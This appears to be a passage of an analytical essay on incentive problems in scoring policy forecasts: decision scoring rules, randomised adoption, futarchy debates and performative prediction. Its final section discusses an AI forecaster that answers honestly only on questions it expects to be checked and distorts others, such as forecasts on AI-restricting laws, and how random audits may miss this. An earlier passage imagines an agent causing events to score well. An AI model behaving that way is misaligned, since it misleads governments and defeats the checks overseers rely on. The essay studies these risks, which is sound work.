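| | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Policy adopted | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
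| Honest | 60% | 10% | A | 0.24 |
| Dishonest | 5% | 10% | B | 0.09 |

The forecaster gets a better score by saying that policy A has almost no chance of success. The legislature then adopts another policy that will probably fail, and the lie is never discovered because nobody tries A.

The lie earns a better score because an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is q(1 − q), which is lowest when the outcome is almost certain, and B is almost certain to fail. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Decision Scoring Rules* that an expert who is paid for accuracy will recommend actions with predictable results, even bad ones.

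A track record wouldn't expose this forecaster. If the same choice came up 100 times, the forecaster would give the adopted policy a 10% chance of success every time and see about 10 successes, so it would be perfectly calibrated. A ministry comparing average scores would prefer the liar's 0.09 to an honest rival's 0.24. An AI could also learn this behaviour without intending to deceive. If a developer trained it on its scores for policies that governments had adopted on its advice, the training would reward pessimism about promising but uncertain policies.

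Markets that pay people for improving on the current forecast have a similar problem. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers the market rates more likely to finish on time. The market puts their chances at 60% and 80%. An expert agrees with the 80% but thinks the weaker developer's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money only by correcting the weaker developer's forecast, and only if that developer gets the job. The expert can therefore profit by pushing the stronger developer's forecast below 70%.

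### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose the policy at random with known probabilities, then divide the score by the probability of the choice made. Suppose the legislature adopts the policy with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. A policy with a 10% chance of adoption is scored one tenth as often, but its score counts ten times as much, so the forecaster's expected penalty is the same as if the legislature had tried both policies. The honest forecasts have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Lying by giving A 5% raises it to 0.63.

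Chen and colleagues prove that every option must have some chance of adoption for scoring to stay honest. If a policy has no chance, two forecasters who disagree only about that policy will have the same expected score, so no formula can reward the one who is right.

With the lottery, the legislature sometimes adopts the policy it expects to be worse, which in the example lowers the average chance of success from 60% to 55%. Using the lottery less often reduces that loss but makes the scores more erratic. If the less promising policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adoption, its Brier score is multiplied by 1,000 when it is adopted. A forecaster who honestly gave it a 10% chance of success would get a penalty of 810 if it were adopted and succeeded. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) gives this volatility as a reason to look for alternatives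 based on proxies.

No legislature will adopt a treaty by lottery. The other countries would have to negotiate for months over a text that a random draw could discard. If the draw picked the option with the worse forecast, legislators would have to explain to voters why they had adopted it. The people living under that treaty would bear the harm, while most of the benefit would go to whoever used the forecaster later.

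Governments can more easily use a lottery to decide where or when a policy starts. Suppose a regulator has to audit 40 AI developers but has inspectors for only 20 a year, so it draws lots for the order. Forecasters predict how much the audits will reduce incidents in the first year, and the 20 developers still waiting provide the comparison. The forecasts can influence whether the regulator continues the audits, but not which developers go first, so forecasters can't lie to influence which forecasts get scored. The comparison ends when the second group's audits begin, so it covers only early effects. It also works badly if the waiting developers copy the precautions of those being audited, and it can't be used for a treaty that binds every country at once, because no group is left waiting.

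A ministry can also judge many forecasts by running a few pilots chosen by lottery. *Information Markets, Decision Markets, Attention Markets, Action Markets* (Alexander, 2022) describes a similar approach for markets on whether scientific studies will replicate. People might bet on 100 studies, then researchers would repeat 10 of them and everyone who bet on the other 90 would get a refund. A ministry could ask an AI to forecast the results of 100 possible pilots, draw 10 by lot, run them, and use the scores to judge how far to trust the other 90 forecasts.

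A forecaster's uncertainty about which option will be chosen may sometimes replace a lottery. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know each option's probability of being chosen, as long as they trust that every option has some chance. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under certain conditions, the decision need not be random if people submit their forecasts without seeing anyone else's, because none of them can then be sure which option will win. A legislature could do this by questioning several AI systems separately and combining their answers. This wouldn't work with copies of one model, which can predict one another's answers.

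### Paying for results

Another remedy is to reward the forecaster for the result as well as for accuracy. Othman and Sandholm, whom Chen and colleagues credit with the first formal analysis of the problem, showed that the right payments can get a single expert to reveal the best option even when the decision-maker always follows the forecast, but that no scoring rule does this for a market with many experts. In a later paper, Chen and colleagues showed that a single expert can be led to recommend the best option for decision-makers with a broad range of preferences.

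Oesterheld and Conitzer's version gives the expert shares in the project. In a simple case, the forecaster recommends a policy and states its chance of success, m. That statement buys m shares, each of which pays $1 if the policy succeeds, for a total price of m²/2. If the true chance is q, the expected profit is

mq − m²/2.

The forecaster's average profit is highest when m equals q, and it is then q²/2. Recommending A honestly earns an average of 18 cents, while recommending B earns half a cent, so the forecaster has a reason to recommend the better policy and to state its chances honestly.

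This remedy suits policy effects unusually well because nobody has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If "no new law" is one of the options, the option with the best expected result also makes the most favourable difference. But the legislature learns much less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can give a strict incentive only for an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of the recommended option's expected result. It can't also reward honesty about how uncertain that result is, and the legislature doesn't learn how far the recommended option beats the alternatives.

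With several experts, the organiser must also stop anyone from betting against the project, because that person would profit from a bad decision.

### Letting a market decide

Robin Hanson's proposal, futarchy, goes further and uses conditional markets to make the decision. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* summarises it in three steps: voters choose a measure of success, traders bet on how each policy would affect it, and the government adopts the policy with the better price. The argument for futarchy is that anyone who knows a price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so the market can gather knowledge that no committee has.

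Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) argues that using a market to make the decision doesn't make its prices reliable. Confounding affects all conditional forecasts, and refunding bets on the option not chosen also distorts what traders are willing to pay. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B always lands on the same side, with a 59% chance that this side is heads. When trading closes, someone flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

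Suppose traders bet on whether each of two coins will land heads. The coin with the higher price at the close is flipped, and bets on the other are refunded. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B if they may learn before the close that it always lands heads or always lands tails. They win if it always lands heads, and they get their money back if it always lands tails, because its price collapses and it isn't flipped. A user of Manifold, a play-money market site, tried this with the truth about B due to be revealed 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B up to about 90%.

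By the close of that market, everyone would know which coin to flip, so the high early price would do no damage. Dynomight then described a version in which the market might close before the news. Each day there is an equal, small chance that trading stops or that the truth about B comes out. Suppose B has only a 45% chance of being the coin that always lands heads. Its fair price U satisfies

U = ½ × 0.45 + ½ × (0.45 + 0.55U),

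which gives 62 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. Whenever trading stops first, the market picks a coin with a 45% chance over one with a 60% chance. In the same way, a bill with very uncertain effects could beat a bill that everyone expects to work better.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), agrees that both versions give badly biased prices, but replies that the bias arises only when news arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. He proposes announcing the moment of decision shortly beforehand and letting people with inside knowledge trade. If the timing is uncertain, each market can offer a third option, waiting. For a law, his proposal would mean using prices from just before a scheduled vote. This answers the coin examples, but leaves no time to amend the bill in response to the prices.

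Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals the market has approved, because occasionally dropping a good change does less harm than adopting a bad one. However, this doesn't meet Chen and colleagues' condition, because a proposal the market rejects still has no chance of adoption. Someone could therefore block a good bill with a false forecast that would never be scored.

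*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a later reply to Hanson, argues that bias remains even if the market has full control over the decision. Its main example is a plan for a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and do slight harm. If traders believe that the market approves such waste only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as a sign of good times and pay a high price for bets on national welfare that count only if the plan is approved. The argument depends on traders sharing that belief. The post's only evidence from a real organisation, a pattern of over-optimism in Ford's internal markets, is circumstantial by its own account.

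The post's objection to rare lotteries is stronger. If a market counts only 1% of the time and officials otherwise follow its prices 80% of the time, a bad contractor could risk about 160 times the value of the contract propping up its own price and still break even. The larger rewards suggested in *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw* would stop the contractor only if enough traders bet large sums against it in a market that almost never counts.

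Alexander's *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026) suggests adding a second layer of markets, in which traders predict today what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. In his hypothetical election, one party's policies would raise GDP by three percentage points more than the other's, but an oil discovery could both raise GDP and help the other party win. Ordinary conditional prices put the first party's advantage at only 1.4 points, while the second layer gives the full three. For Dynomight's coin B, the second layer gives the correct 59%, provided that the truth about the coin is revealed before those final prices are set.

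The same idea could help with AI forecasters. An evaluator could ask a system today to predict two forecasts that a separate panel will make on the eve of the vote, one of incidents with the law and one of incidents without it. The evaluator could score both predictions once the panel answers, whether or not the law passes. As with reciprocal scoring, though, no one could check the panel's forecast for the rejected option.

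### Forecasts that change the outcome

A published forecast can also change the outcome it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. Suppose companies invest in complying with a new law only if they expect it to work. If an influential AI publishes a 70% chance of success, they invest, and the law has a 70% chance of succeeding. If it publishes 10%, they don't invest, and the chance is 10%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The AI can therefore expect a better score by publishing the forecast that makes the law likely to fail, without lying.

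Scoring can also give a forecaster an incentive to influence the outcome directly. Traders had bet on which words Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, would use in a call with investors. As Alexander recounts, its chief executive ended the call by reading out several of those words. He was joking, and the market was small, but an AI agent with access to email and money might find it easier to cause an event than to predict it. Paying forecasters in shares increases this risk, because they also gain if someone inflates the measurement of success.

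An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping a random sample of forecasts secret until the outcome is known, and scoring only those. A forecast that nobody reads can't influence companies or voters. But advice to a ministry is useful only if the ministry reads it. In its instructions for decision forecasts, FutureSearch tells the model that it "will influence the decision". That does no harm if nobody rewards the model for its score on those forecasts, but a developer who trained it on those scores would bring back the incentive to steer the decision.

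Election forecasts can have the same effect if voters respond to them. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), an overview of market designs, cites research on this type of problem. In one setting from that research, good equilibria exist only if some of the people who can affect the outcome are unlikely to trade.

### Betting on one scenario

Contests can distort forecasts even when nobody acts on them. Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster who wants to win should pick one scenario and answer every question as if that scenario were certain. In a hypothetical contest, every question depends on whether Congress passes an AI law, which has a 50% chance of passing. Each event being forecast has a 90% chance of happening if the law passes and a 10% chance if it fails.

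| Strategy | Brier score if the law passes | Brier score if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Assume that it passes: 90% for everything | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Assume that it fails: 10% for everything | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

An honest forecaster has the best average score, but will almost never win a contest with many questions if a different rival bets on each scenario. Adding questions that depend on the same law doesn't fix this. The winner of a 2022 contest said, "I tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

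This strategy can affect a leaderboard even if no AI system adopts it deliberately. If developers enter dozens of systems with different biases, the one whose bias suits that year's events will tend to come first. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems bet on scenarios this way. They recommend testing over several separate periods and moving the forecast dates as well as the resolution dates, so that a single election or crisis affects only one test. Many forecasts about AI laws depend on how fast AI advances, so a system that wins by assuming rapid progress may be overconfident when a ministry asks it about the next five years.

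### When the forecaster's motives are in doubt

Some governments will worry that an AI has its own reasons to mislead them, perhaps about a law that would restrict AI. A good record on resolved questions supports the AI's other forecasts only if the AI can't tell which forecasts someone will check, or has no reason to treat them differently.

Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI distorts its forecasts whenever it expects that nobody will check them. Such an AI would still answer honestly on the questions that resolve, because it would expect those answers to be checked, so it would score as well as an honest AI. A thousand excellent scores would show that the AI can forecast well, but they would leave the ministry's estimate at 5%.

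Checks are informative if the AI can't tell which questions will be checked. An evaluator can ensure this by collecting all the forecasts first and then choosing at random which to check, as with the 10 pilots out of 100. If the AI distorts 5% of its answers, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of including at least one distorted answer.

However, an evaluator may check a distorted answer without recognising the distortion. If the AI says 5% when it believes 60%, its expected Brier score worsens by 0.30, so frequent lies of that size would soon be noticeable. Saying 60% instead of 70% could easily change a close vote, but it worsens the expected score by only 0.01. If the AI did that on one question in twenty, its average score would worsen by 0.0005. Detecting this would take nearly 7,000 checks, even if the evaluator had the honest forecasts for comparison.

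Random checks also give little protection against a single lie on the question that matters most. If an AI answers 10,000 questions honestly except for one about a treaty, and the evaluator checks 1% of them, the lie has a 99% chance of going undetected. The chance is higher if the question is about the treaty's effects over ten years, because the evaluator can't observe the missing outcome even if that question is selected. An AI can also infer from the wording of a question about a global treaty's effect by 2036 that nobody will score the answer soon, and perhaps that nobody ever will.

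The ministry then has to rely on the other condition, that the AI has no reason to treat unchecked questions differently. A forecasting record on car deliveries or football is weak evidence of this, because the AI probably has nothing to gain from misleading anyone about them. Its record on short-term questions about AI regulation is better evidence, although the AI may answer those honestly only because it expects to be checked. The ministry could also ask about pairs of laws that differ only in whether they restrict AI companies or some other industry, and check whether the forecasts differ without good reason. A capable model might recognise that as a test too.

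If the ministry knows what the forecaster stands to gain from a decision, it may be able to offset that incentive. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that reward honesty even when experts care which decision the government makes. That could work for a company with a known financial interest in a law. It is much harder for an AI, because the ministry may not know what the AI is trying to achieve or whether a better score matters to it.
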